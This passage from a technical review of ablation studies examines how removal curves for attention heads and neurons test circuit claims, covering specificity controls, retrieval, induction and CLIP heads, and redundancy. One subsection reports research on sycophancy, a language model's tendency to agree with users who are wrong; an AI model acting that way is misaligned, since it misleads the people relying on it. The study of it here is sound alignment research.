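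Task specificity also depends on dose. When Li and Subramani took the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the average gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. Among the coarser circuits, the one for addition was task-specific in most models at 1%, but at 5% and above, ablating most circuits harmed other tasks about as much as their own.

### The same heads on different tasks

The specificity gap keeps the task fixed and changes the circuit, so it never has to compare scores on different tasks. But it can be misleading if one circuit is larger or generally more destructive than another. The alternative is to keep the heads fixed and change the task:

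task contrast = D_A(S) − D_B(S),

where S is the set of heads chosen for task A. This holds the intervention constant, but now the two tasks may differ in how easily any damage affects them. A random baseline for the contrast helps with this problem. The researcher calculates the same difference for each random set and checks whether the circuit's contrast is unusually large.

Huang did this for the five selected heads in GPT-2 small, using copying as task A and simple addition as task B. Ablating the heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats on copying and 0.273 nats on addition, a contrast of 0.139. For random sets, the average contrast was 0.011, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of −0.130 to 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 prompts per task instead of 200. In that run, the contrast shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274,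 although ablating the selected heads still harmed copying more than ablating random ones.

These heads are therefore selective, but the GPT-2 small results give no reliable evidence that they are task-specific. In DistilGPT2, the contrast for its own top five heads was 0.492 nats, compared with an average of 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). Addition is a weak control in both models because neither can do it.

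A crossed design ablates two sets of components and measures both tasks each time. If S_A and S_B are the sets chosen for tasks A and B, the interaction is

D_A(S_A) − D_B(S_A) + D_B(S_B) − D_A(S_B).

If task A loses an extra 0.3 logits under every ablation, that amount is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used this design with languages as the tasks. In 17 models, they ablated neurons selective for Chinese or English and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 models, ablating the English neurons did not measurably hurt English more than Chinese. Either contrast alone could mislead, because Chinese might be easier to disrupt. The interaction between the ablated neurons and the language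 of the text was positive in all 17 models, which is better evidence that the neurons are language-specific. However, which language's neurons appeared more selective depended on how Wu and colleagues ranked them.

A positive interaction can also arise without task specificity if every ablation harms one task more than the other by the same factor. Suppose ablating S_A causes a harm of 1.2 on task A and 0.6 on task B, while ablating S_B causes 0.6 and 0.3. The interaction is 0.3, even though both ablations harm task A twice as much as task B. The researcher can catch this by checking that each set harms its own task more than the other set does. Here S_B fails, because it causes a harm of only 0.3 on task B, while S_A causes 0.6.

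### Choosing control tasks

The intact model should score well above chance on a control task, so that ablation has room to lower the score. In Li and Subramani's experiments, Gemma 2 2B Instruct scored 57% on Boolean logic, where chance is 50%, and 98% on CopyColors, where chance is 25%. A loss of 7 points therefore brings Boolean logic down to chance but removes only about a tenth of the margin on CopyColors. Choosing a different control is better than dividing each loss by the intact score minus chance, which would be another ratio with a very small denominator. The small margin on Boolean logic also makes the circuits' low necessity on that task hard to interpret.

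Tasks that are too easy for the model cause the opposite problem when scored by accuracy. OLMo 1B scored 99.6% on greater-than in Xu's study. Ablating its greater-than heads reduced the average logit gap between right and wrong years by 1.98, from about 5, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. If greater-than had been a control task scored by accuracy, it would have looked unharmed, and a circuit for some other task would have looked more specific than it was.

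The researcher should measure the intact model's scores on the exact prompts used for ablation. Xu found that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on only 57% of IOI prompts, while the original IOI study reported 99.3%. The two studies used different prompts, and a task that works well as a control with one set of prompts may produce near-chance scores with another.

Even tasks with similar intact scores can differ in how much ablation harms them, and the random-head curve measures this directly. If removing eight random heads lowers the target score by 0.24 logits and the control score by 0.02, almost any damage will look specific to the target. A better control would also lose about 0.24 logits. When no such task is available, the researcher can subtract each task's average loss under random ablation from its loss under circuit ablation before comparing the tasks. In Huang's first run,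 this reduces the contrast only from 0.139 to 0.128 nats, so unequal sensitivity to random damage explains little of it.

Matching is easiest when the researcher can build both tasks. Makou and colleagues trained models to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using a memorised table, depending on a cue in the prompt. They required that ablating all the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impair copying and spare the memorised rule, and that ablating the MLP blocks in those layers do the reverse. The second ablation matters because it shows that the memorised rule can also be impaired.

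The choice of controls also depends on what the circuit is supposed to do. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the top 1% of units for various grammatical phenomena. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Different kinds of agreement relied on many of the same units, so those units would fail a test of specificity to subject-verb agreement if the controls were other kinds of agreement, but might well pass a test of specificity to agreement in general if the control were arithmetic.

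Harm to a related task is a problem only if the claim rules it out. If the claim is that certain heads copy names, removing them should also harm other name-copying tasks. A good set of controls includes a related task that the ablation should harm if the claim is true, a similar task that it should not harm, and at least one unrelated task. The researcher should choose these tasks before measuring the curve and report the harm to each one separately at every dose, because an average could hide severe damage to one of them.

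## What published removal curves show

Published removal curves vary widely. In one model, removing about 4% of the heads eliminates performance on a task, while in another, removing a similar share lowers the target behaviour by only 10 percentage points out of 75. How the studies rank heads explains part of this difference.

### A steep and selective curve for retrieval heads

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports the clearest separation between chosen and random heads. It uses NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text and asks about it in different words. For example, the sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who lives in France.

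Their ranking score, LOCOS, measures how much a head raises the logit of the correct answer when it reads the relevant sentence. A head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. If φⱼ is the contribution of token j to the answer's logit, the relevant sentence has n tokens and the whole text has N, the score is

(sum of φⱼ inside the sentence) − n/(N − n) × (sum of φⱼ outside it).

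The factor n/(N − n) scales the rest of the text down to the length of the sentence. An older method, token matching, gives high scores to heads whose most-attended token is the one the model outputs next. It works for literal copying but can miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki".

Gema and colleagues ablated between 5 and 50 heads and tested the model on 800 held-out questions. They replaced each head's query vector, which controls where the head attends, with its average. The head then attends roughly evenly across the text but still writes to the residual stream, so this ablation is less complete than replacing the head's output. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B and use ROUGE-L, which measures overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact model scored 0.401.

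| Heads ranked by | Score without top 5 | Score without top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching on literal retrieval | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 at every dose, so it never lowered the score by more than 0.043. Removing LOCOS heads therefore lowered the score by at least 0.037 more than removing random heads at a dose of five heads, and by at least 0.358 more at 50 heads, which is 4.3% of the model's total. In five of the six models tested, removing the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, the score fell to about 0.1.

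One objection is that the result is circular, because LOCOS picks heads that write towards the answer, and removing them must lower the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues tested this by removing the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the relevant sentence. The score after removal stayed near the random-head baseline. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because a head can also score negative by writing against the answer when it reads the relevant sentence. A cleaner control would remove a set of heads that matched the LOCOS heads in total contribution to the answer's logit.

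Depth is another possible explanation, since the baseline drew random heads from the whole model. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. A layer-matched baseline would show whether other late heads are just as important.

Retrieval collapsed when the heads were removed, but performance stayed near its intact level on the three control tasks Gema and colleagues used: naming the country a city belongs to, answering questions about well-known facts, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Because the control prompts are short, they do not distinguish retrieval from other uses of a long text. Removing the same heads also impaired literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less steeply. The results support calling these retrieval heads, but not the narrower claim that they serve only non-literal retrieval.

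The effect carried over to other long-text tasks, though unevenly. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. Across six models and these two benchmarks, removing the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in six of the 12 comparisons. Removing heads ranked by token matching lowered MuSiQue accuracy more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

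A simpler version of the ranking score also did well. Gema and colleagues kept the formula but replaced each token's logit contribution with the attention it received. Removing the top 50 heads by this measure left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148, much lower than with either form of token matching. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the top 20 heads did more damage with the simpler ranking than with LOCOS, leaving scores of 0.118 and 0.369 respectively. Much of the advantage over token matching may therefore come from comparing the relevant sentence with the rest of the text, and less from measuring what the heads write.

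### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Two rankings of heads can both beat random removal, so researchers also compare rankings with each other. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this for two explanations of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. One explanation is that induction heads find and copy earlier patterns, and the other is that function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country".

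Each head's induction score measured its attention on repeated sequences of random tokens. Its function-vector score came from averaging its output over prompts with correct examples, inserting that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

Yin and Steinhardt ranked heads by induction score and by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads under each ranking and compared this with removing random heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with 100 prompts per task. Removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, but the two curves converged as more heads were removed.

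The convergence is misleading because the two rankings share more heads at higher doses. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score had no heads in common. But in most models, the top heads by either score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by the other, so a dose of 10% or 20% would include many of the same heads under both rankings.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and sparing the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads was still very damaging. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads in these models therefore came from heads that scored highly on both measures.

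This is good evidence that the induction score alone poorly predicts which heads matter for these tasks. It is weaker evidence about how the important heads work, because the spared heads had both properties. The function-vector ranking also has a built-in advantage because it measures an effect on in-context tasks, while the induction ranking measures attention on random tokens.

The outcome also depended on how behaviour was measured. Earlier work on induction heads measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Because both measures are called "in-context learning", a removal curve should be labelled with exactly what its vertical axis measures.

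### Brain similarity and effect on the answer

Pinier and colleagues compared five head rankings on their pattern-completion task in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They removed heads cumulatively by zero ablation and subtracted the average result of five random removals of the same size. The table gives the largest excess accuracy loss on the curve averaged across models.

| Heads ranked by | Largest excess loss (points) | Share of heads removed |
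|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the correct answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain recordings | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attention to the symbol that occurs once | 0.3 or less | – |

A later and lower peak suggests that the ranking mixes the important heads with many unimportant ones.

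The first row is the least surprising, since ranking heads by their effect on the answer should find heads that affect it. The second row is more informative because Pinier and colleagues chose those heads for having similar outputs for the same pattern in German words, English words and symbols. That criterion doesn't include whether the model answers correctly, yet removing these heads lowered the score by about 21 points more than removing random ones.

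Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing the most brain-like heads first did more harm than random removal in 15 of the 17 models. Yet the average correlation between a head's brain score and its estimated effect on the answer was only 0.017. These results are compatible because correlations over all of a model's heads mostly reflect the many heads with little effect, so they may miss a modest concentration of important heads near the top of the ranking. The random sets also matched the brain-based sets only in the number of heads, so the brain-like heads could be in more sensitive layers. The curve supports the paper's main negative conclusion, that resemblance to brain activity is a poor way to find the heads a model relies on, but it is not strong evidence that the brain-like heads have a special role.

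### A modest gap with layer-matched controls

*Thought Anchors* tested a ranking of heads based only on attention, with controls matched by layer. For each head, the study measured how much attention every sentence in a chain of reasoning received from later sentences. It then scored the head by the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest. The highest-scoring heads are called receiver heads.

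The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Converting the accuracies quoted earlier into harm gives these figures for the two larger doses, in percentage points:

| | 256 heads | 512 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from removing receiver heads | 15.3 | 36.1 |
| Harm from removing control heads | 11.4 | 27.1 |
| Excess harm | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Harm ratio | 1.34 | 1.33 |

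At both doses, removing receiver heads did about a third more damage than removing random heads from the same layers, although the excess harm more than doubled between doses. Removing random heads did enough harm here for the ratio to be meaningful. The result suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than their neighbours, but that most of the loss would occur after removing any set of that many heads from those layers.

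The comparison may understate the difference, because the controls overlapped with the receiver heads in crowded layers. The ranking was also fairly noisy. It used only 20 reasoning traces from ten problems, and kurtosis scores from the two halves of the problems correlated at 0.67. Huang's ranking was far more stable, but on a much simpler task.

A larger problem is the choice of doses. *Thought Anchors* uses the top 16 receiver heads to identify important sentences, but the smallest dose was 128 heads, eight times as many. The curve therefore provides almost no evidence about whether those 16 matter. Doses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads would have tested them directly.

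### Weak separation for a naming shortcut

Ranking heads by their measured individual effects does not guarantee a steep removal curve. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters and 448 heads that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model tends to follow the names even when they contradict the descriptions.

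The researchers moved each name to the next option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description, which they call the shortcut rate. The behaviour under study is a fault, so harming it means lowering the shortcut rate.

Khan and colleagues mean-ablated each head alone on 80 questions. They ranked the heads by how much this narrowed the score gap between the option with the correct name and the one with the correct description. They then removed the top heads together on 160 questions whose option sets were not used for the ranking. The random figures are averages over five random sets of heads, and the last two columns give accuracy on 320 questions with the names in their proper places. All values are percentages.

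| Heads removed | Shortcut rate, top heads | Shortcut rate, random heads | Normal accuracy, top heads | Normal accuracy, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| 5 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 88.8 | 89.7 |
| 10 | 66.9 | 73.6 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| 20 | 65.0 | 72.5 | 87.2 | 89.2 |
| 40 | 40.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| 80 | 29.4 | 66.8 | 41.9 | 85.2 |

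The curve is close to monotone. Harm falls by 1.9 points (three of 160 questions) between one ablated head and three, and by 0.7 points (one question) between five and ten. The Spearman correlation between dose and harm is 0.93, and the downward share is about 5%.

Selectivity is much weaker. With up to 20 heads removed, the excess harm never exceeds 7.5 points. With ten removed, the 95% interval for the shortcut rate runs from 59.3% to 73.7%, which just includes the random average of 73.6%. A paired comparison would be more precise, but with five random sets it could not have reached the usual threshold for significance even if removing the top heads had done more harm than removing any random set. Twenty heads make up 4.5% of this model's total, about the same share whose removal eliminated retrieval in Qwen3-8B.

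The gap widens to 29.4 points at 40 heads and 37.4 at 80, but by then the model is failing more broadly. Removing the top 80 heads lowers normal accuracy by 48.4 points, more than the 45.6-point fall in the shortcut rate. Removing random sets of 80 heads lowers normal accuracy by only 5.1 points. The top 80 heads are therefore very important to the model, but the curve does not show that they are specific to the shortcut.

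Another experiment by Khan and colleagues makes it unlikely that normal accuracy falls just because the model can no longer read the names. The model reads each option's score from a marker token in front of the option. When they stopped these markers from attending to their own option's name in layers 14 to 17, the shortcut rate on the held-out questions fell from 75.0% to 19.4%, but normal accuracy barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. The model can evidently answer from the descriptions when it can't use the names, so the top 80 heads must do more than read names.

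The same experiment shows that a localised mechanism can still produce a weak curve. The name reaches the decision through a narrow set of connections in the middle layers, but many heads carry it. The ten heads with the largest individual effects accounted for only 29% of the total positive effect. Blocking the connections removes only the reading of names, while removing whole heads also removes everything else they do.

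The shape of the curve also depended on how the names were moved, even when the same heads were removed. When Khan and colleagues swapped only the first two names, removing 20 heads lowered the shortcut rate from 74.3% to 60.8%, and removing 80 lowered it to 4.1%. When they shuffled the names at random, removing 20 heads lowered the rate from 42.5% to 23.8%, but it rose back to 31.2% with 80 removed. The random-shuffle curve comes from only 80 questions, so its exact shape is uncertain.

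### Similar results from different rankings in CLIP

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also tried to remove an unwanted behaviour in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. CLIP models match images with text, and writing in an image can mislead them. For example, they can classify a picture of a cat with the word "Goose" on it as a goose. Liu and colleagues looked for heads that read such writing, suppressed them and measured how much object recognition improved.

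The heads were ranked in two main ways, both of which start by training a dictionary, a separate network that breaks the heads' outputs into simpler features. Text attribution measures how strongly a head's features depend on the parts of an image that contain writing. The Clarity Score measures the similarity among images that activate a feature. Heads that respond to text tend to have low Clarity Scores because unrelated images can all contain writing.

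The next table compares three rankings of heads in two sizes of CLIP, B/16 and the larger H/14. The correlations are between each ranking and the measured effect of suppressing each head alone. The gains are percentage-point increases in accuracy on images with misleading text from suppressing all the selected heads together.

| Ranking | Correlation, B/16 | Correlation, H/14 | Gain, B/16 | Gain, H/14 |
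|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, one dictionary section per head | 0.569 | 0.350 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Text attribution, one shared dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| Clarity Score | 0.712 | 0.404 | 19.1 | 14.9 |

In B/16, the rankings that agree better with individual effects also select more effective groups. In H/14, the order is reversed. The Clarity Score has the highest correlation and the smallest gain, although all three gains are within 3 points of each other. Its correlation and gain come from separate scoring runs, so the exact order is uncertain. Even so, the results give little reason to prefer one of these rankings over the others in H/14.

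The groups may also differ in size, because Liu and colleagues select every head whose score is far enough from its layer's average, not a fixed number of heads. A larger group could produce a larger gain even if its ranking were no better. Comparing the rankings at equal head counts, as Gema and colleagues did, would remove this difference.

Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of suppression. In each selected head, they set the share of the image summary token's attention that goes to itself to α, and assigned the remaining 1 − α to the parts of the image. Object accuracy rose steadily as α went from 0 to 1. However, α = 0 is not the intact model. If 30% of the summary token's attention normally goes to itself, any α below 0.3 raises the head's attention to the image above its usual level. Part of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from undoing this artificial increase, so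 a removal curve should start from the intact model's own attention.

Suppression was at least specific to misleading text. On average across five CLIP models, it raised accuracy on the attacked images in RTA-100 from 55.1% to 69.9% with the Clarity Score and to 70.8% with text attribution. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.0 and 0.4 points, respectively.

### Heads involved in sycophancy

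Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and AI alignment researchers want to know whether a few components cause it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three forms of sycophancy in the language model Gemma-2-9B-it. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to respond as someone who wanted harmony, sought approval or feared conflict.

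Jain and colleagues ablated each of 96 heads in six layers and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Ablating 26 of the heads disrupted harmony-seeking responses more than approval-seeking or conflict-avoiding ones. They found no heads that were selective for either of the other two kinds.

Ablating the most important heads for harmony-seeking together disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. These results cover only single heads and one group, so they do not form a full removal curve, but they count against the idea that a small set of heads switches on this kind of sycophancy.

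The evidence for 26 selective heads is less secure. If harmony-seeking responses were easier to disrupt in general, many heads would appear selective for them and few or none for the other two kinds, which is what Jain and colleagues found. Running the same comparison on random heads would test this explanation.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of harm for this purpose. It rises with any change in the predicted words, including changes that leave the model just as sycophantic. It is also never negative, so it cannot show whether an ablation made the behaviour stronger or weaker. The same study used another language model to rate how sycophantic the intact model's responses were. Rating the ablated model's responses the same way at several doses, alongside a random-head baseline, would give a removal curve for sycophancy itself.

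### Designs and outcomes compared

| Study | Behaviour | Ranking | Dose | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | Retrieval from long texts | Contribution to the answer's logit | 5 to 50 heads | Random heads, lowest-ranked heads, rival rankings | Steep and selective |
| Yin and Steinhardt | In-context learning | Function-vector and induction scores | 1% to 20% of heads | Random heads, rival ranking | Function-vector heads matter more for accuracy; induction heads close to random in larger models once overlap is removed |
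| Pinier and colleagues | Pattern completion | Five scores, including brain similarity | Cumulative removal | Five random orders | Excess loss from near zero to 42.6 points, depending on the ranking |
| *Thought Anchors* | Mathematical reasoning | Concentration of attention on a few sentences | 256 and 512 heads | Layer-matched heads | About a third more harm than controls |
| Khan and colleagues | Following option names | Individual effect | 1 to 80 heads | Five random sets | Weak up to 20 heads, then large but with general damage |
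| Liu and colleagues | Being misled by text in images | Text attribution and Clarity Score | One group, at several strengths | Rival rankings | Similar gains from different rankings in the larger model |
| Jain and colleagues | Three forms of sycophancy | Individual effect | Single heads and one group | Effect of the whole layer | Group effect below 5% of the layer's |

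## When the response is flat

A removal curve is flat wherever ablating more heads does no further harm. The simplest explanation is that those heads don't matter for the task. But the score may also have reached its floor or ceiling, an earlier removal may have broken a chain that the heads belong to, or other heads may be able to do the same job. These explanations support different conclusions about the circuit, and the curve alone is often not enough to tell them apart.

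### Redundant heads and heads in series

Suppose a model scores 1 on a task when intact and 0 when it fails, and the proposed circuit is two heads, A and B. Let a and b be 1 while a head is in place and 0 once the researcher has ablated it. If either head is enough on its own, the heads are redundant and the score is

F = a + b − ab.

Ablating either A or B alone leaves a score of 1, so each head's individual effect is 0. Ablating both leaves a score of 0, so their joint effect is 1. The removal curve therefore stays at 0 when one head is removed and rises to 1 when both are.

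If B can only use what A writes, the heads are in series and the score is F = ab. Ablating either head brings the score to 0, so each has an individual effect of 1, but ablating both also has an effect of only 1. The curve jumps at the first head and then stays flat.

The additivity ratio summarises the difference. It is the joint harm divided by the sum of the individual effects:

D({A, B}) / (e_A + e_B) = 1 + I / (e_A + e_B),

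where I is the interaction between the heads, as before.

| How the heads work | Harm without A | Harm without B | Harm without both | Additivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |
| Each supplies half the score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/0, infinite |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Real heads are rarely perfect substitutes. If two heads each had an individual effect of 0.1 and their joint harm were 1, the ratio of joint harm to the sum of individual effects would be 5. The ratio also depends on the number of heads. A chain in which every head has to work has a ratio of 0.1 with ten heads and 0.5 with two, so different ratios can describe the same arrangement.

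A ratio below 1 points to a chain or a floor when an experiment removes heads, but to redundancy when it restores them. Suppose both heads start out ablated and either one is enough. Restoring A gains 1, restoring B gains 1, and restoring both still gains only 1, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 in a removal experiment is easy to misread as redundancy because the second removal is partly redundant. A reader who sees such a ratio described as "redundant" should check which kind of experiment produced it.

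A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that heads work independently, either. Suppose two previous-token heads can each supply what an induction head needs. Removing either previous-token head alone has no effect, removing the induction head alone has an effect of 1, and removing all three also has an effect of 1. The ratio is therefore 1, even though the circuit contains both a redundant pair and a chain.

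### Floors and ceilings that imitate both patterns

Two heads that work independently can look redundant or serial when the score is accuracy. Suppose each head adds 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. On a prompt where the intact difference is 3, removing one head leaves 1 and removing both leaves −1. The model fails only after the second removal, as it would with redundant heads. On a harder prompt where the intact difference is 1, removing one head leaves −1 and removing both leaves −3. The model fails after the first removal, as it would with heads in series. The additivity ratio of the logit difference is 1 on both prompts.

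Log-probability has no floor, but it also flattens near its ceiling. With two possible answers, a logit difference of 10 gives the right one a probability of nearly 1. If two independent heads each contribute 8 to that difference, removing one leaves 2 and lowers the log-probability by only 0.13 nats. Removing both leaves −6 and lowers it by 6.0 nats, so the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the single drops is about 24. When the intact model is very confident, a high ratio in log-probability is therefore weak evidence of redundancy until the researcher has checked the logits.

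### Why redundant heads end up last

Ranking heads by individual effect mixes redundant heads with heads that do nothing, because both have effects near zero. The order within that part of the ranking is mostly noise.

For example, suppose 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have clear individual effects on some task and the other 134 have none, but two of those 134 are a redundant pair. A researcher who takes the top 20 heads as the circuit fills the last ten places more or less at random, with about a one in 200 chance of including both members of the pair. If the circuit includes only one of them, removing the whole circuit leaves the other in place, and the curve doesn't show that the pair matters.

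If the set does include both heads, harm jumps when the second one is removed. That head's increment then includes all of the harm and its partner's includes none, although the two are interchangeable. Removing them in the opposite order would reverse this.

Greedy selection does not solve this problem when two heads are perfectly redundant. Ablating either head alone has no effect, so greedy selection has to remove one of them by chance before the other's effect can be measured.

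### Edges that matter together

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested for this gap between single and joint effects in circuits made of edges, the connections between components. The method repeatedly cuts a model's least important edges and trains an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original output. Each cut edge carries the activation it would have on a matching prompt with a different answer. The experiments covered four tasks and eight models, with three training runs for each combination.

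Each circuit then went through two tests. The first measured how many edges lowered accuracy by at least 5 points when removed individually. The second compared removing the whole circuit at once with removing the same number of random edges. The table gives medians.

| Task | Edges that matter alone | Intact accuracy | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15% | 99% | 52% | 98% |
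| Subject-verb agreement | 4% | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Copying a repeated pair | 12% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Completing a Python docstring | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Single ablations would lead a researcher to discard most of the edges in these circuits, but removing all the edges together destroys the behaviour or reduces it to chance. Agreement falls well below its chance level of 50%, probably because the cut edges carry activations that favour the opposite answer.

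Despite these numbers, the edges may not be redundant. A typical docstring circuit has about 500 edges, so ablating any one could reduce the margin slightly without changing many answers. The single-edge tests also used only 96 prompts, so a difference of 5 points is about five answers. In circuits with at most eight edges, the median share of edges that mattered individually was 100%, which is consistent with each edge having a smaller effect in larger circuits.

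Senthil Kumar also removed edges two at a time, in 169,476 ablations. Every circuit tested had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two individual effects, but in 87% of the strong interactions the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The suggested reason is that one removal uses up much of the available logit margin, leaving less for the other to reduce.

The 87% figure is little evidence against redundancy among the many edges with no individual effect, which are the ones in question. A joint effect can fall well short of the sum of the individual effects only if at least one of the edges has a sizeable effect alone.

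Some of those edges may be unnecessary. The study tested every subset of edges in the 19 circuits with no more than 13 edges. In 11 of these circuits, no smaller subset preserved accuracy to within 5 points. In the most redundant of the other eight, 3 of the 12 edges were enough. Training also shaped all of these circuits to work with few edges, so unmodified models may well have more redundancy.

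### The top five induction heads in six models

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang ablated small sets of heads in six unmodified models. In each model, Wang chose the five heads with the strongest induction-head attention pattern. The table shows how much copying ability each model lost when Wang ablated these five heads, the rest of the larger group described earlier, or the whole group.

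| Model | Without the top five | Without the rest of the group | Without the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

(In GPT-2 large and the two Pythia models, one or two of the top five lie outside the group. Losses above 100% mean that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the original one.)

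The results range from 3.6% to 63.7%, and the highest comes from GPT-Neo, where removing random heads also destroyed most of the copying. The two results near zero are more interesting. The top five heads in GPT-2 medium have the expected attention pattern, but removing them barely affects copying.

The five heads matter more once the rest of the group is gone. Removing them lowers performance by 4.7 points when the other 42 heads in the group are in place, and by 18.0 points (the difference between 93.4% and 75.4%) when those 42 are already missing. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but some of the increase could be a ceiling effect, because Wang's measure is based on log-probability and the intact model predicts the repeated tokens well.

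The dose may also have been too low. Wang describes the larger GPT-2 models as extreme cases of compensation, but they may have many more than five heads that copy. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Pythia-2.8B is larger than either and lost 41.3%. Ablating the top 10, 20 and 40 heads in the same ranking would show whether the curve turns upwards.

Wang split GPT-2 small's group of 30 heads further. One head, in layer 4, passes on the previous token, and its weights match the inputs of all five induction heads especially well. Removing it alone destroyed 1.9% of the copying. Removing the 24 heads other than this one and the top five destroyed the 13.5% quoted earlier. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, which is 4.7 times the sum of the two separate effects. A plausible explanation is that some of the 24 can also pass on the previous token, so the induction heads keep their input until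 both sources are gone.

The ratio for the whole group depends on how the group is divided. Splitting the 30 heads into the top five, the layer-4 head and the other 24 gives 94.7/76.2, or 1.24, while splitting them into the top five and the other 25 gives 94.7/133.7, or 0.71. Wang describes the excess over 1 as redundancy and the shortfall as overlap. Both could be true of the circuit in the three-head example above, where interchangeable heads feed a later stage and losing either stage breaks the same chain. But the two-way split was bound to give a shortfall, because its parts add up to 133.7% and only about 100% can be lost. Reports of an additivity ratio should list the parts that went into the sum.

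### Predictions that survive the loss of their circuit

Redundancy is easier to recognise when a researcher tests both the circuit alone and the model without the circuit. If both produce the behaviour, the model has at least two ways of producing it.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) ran both tests on a five-layer model they trained on children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. For each of 16 prompts, they ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the next word and searched for a small set that could reproduce at least 95% of that probability with every other MLP neuron zeroed. They then zeroed the set and kept everything else.

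The next table gives the probability p of the expected word for three prompts. The last column gives the drop from the intact model in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which doesn't flatten as p approaches 1.

| Prompt and expected word | Neurons | Intact | Set alone | Without the set | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" eat | 11 | 98.3% | 94.0% | 19.5% | 5.5 |
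| "She opened the book and started to" read | 10 | 88.8% | 85.3% | 52.9% | 2.0 |
| "She brushed her hair and looked in the" mirror | 3 | 99.9% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 4.7 |

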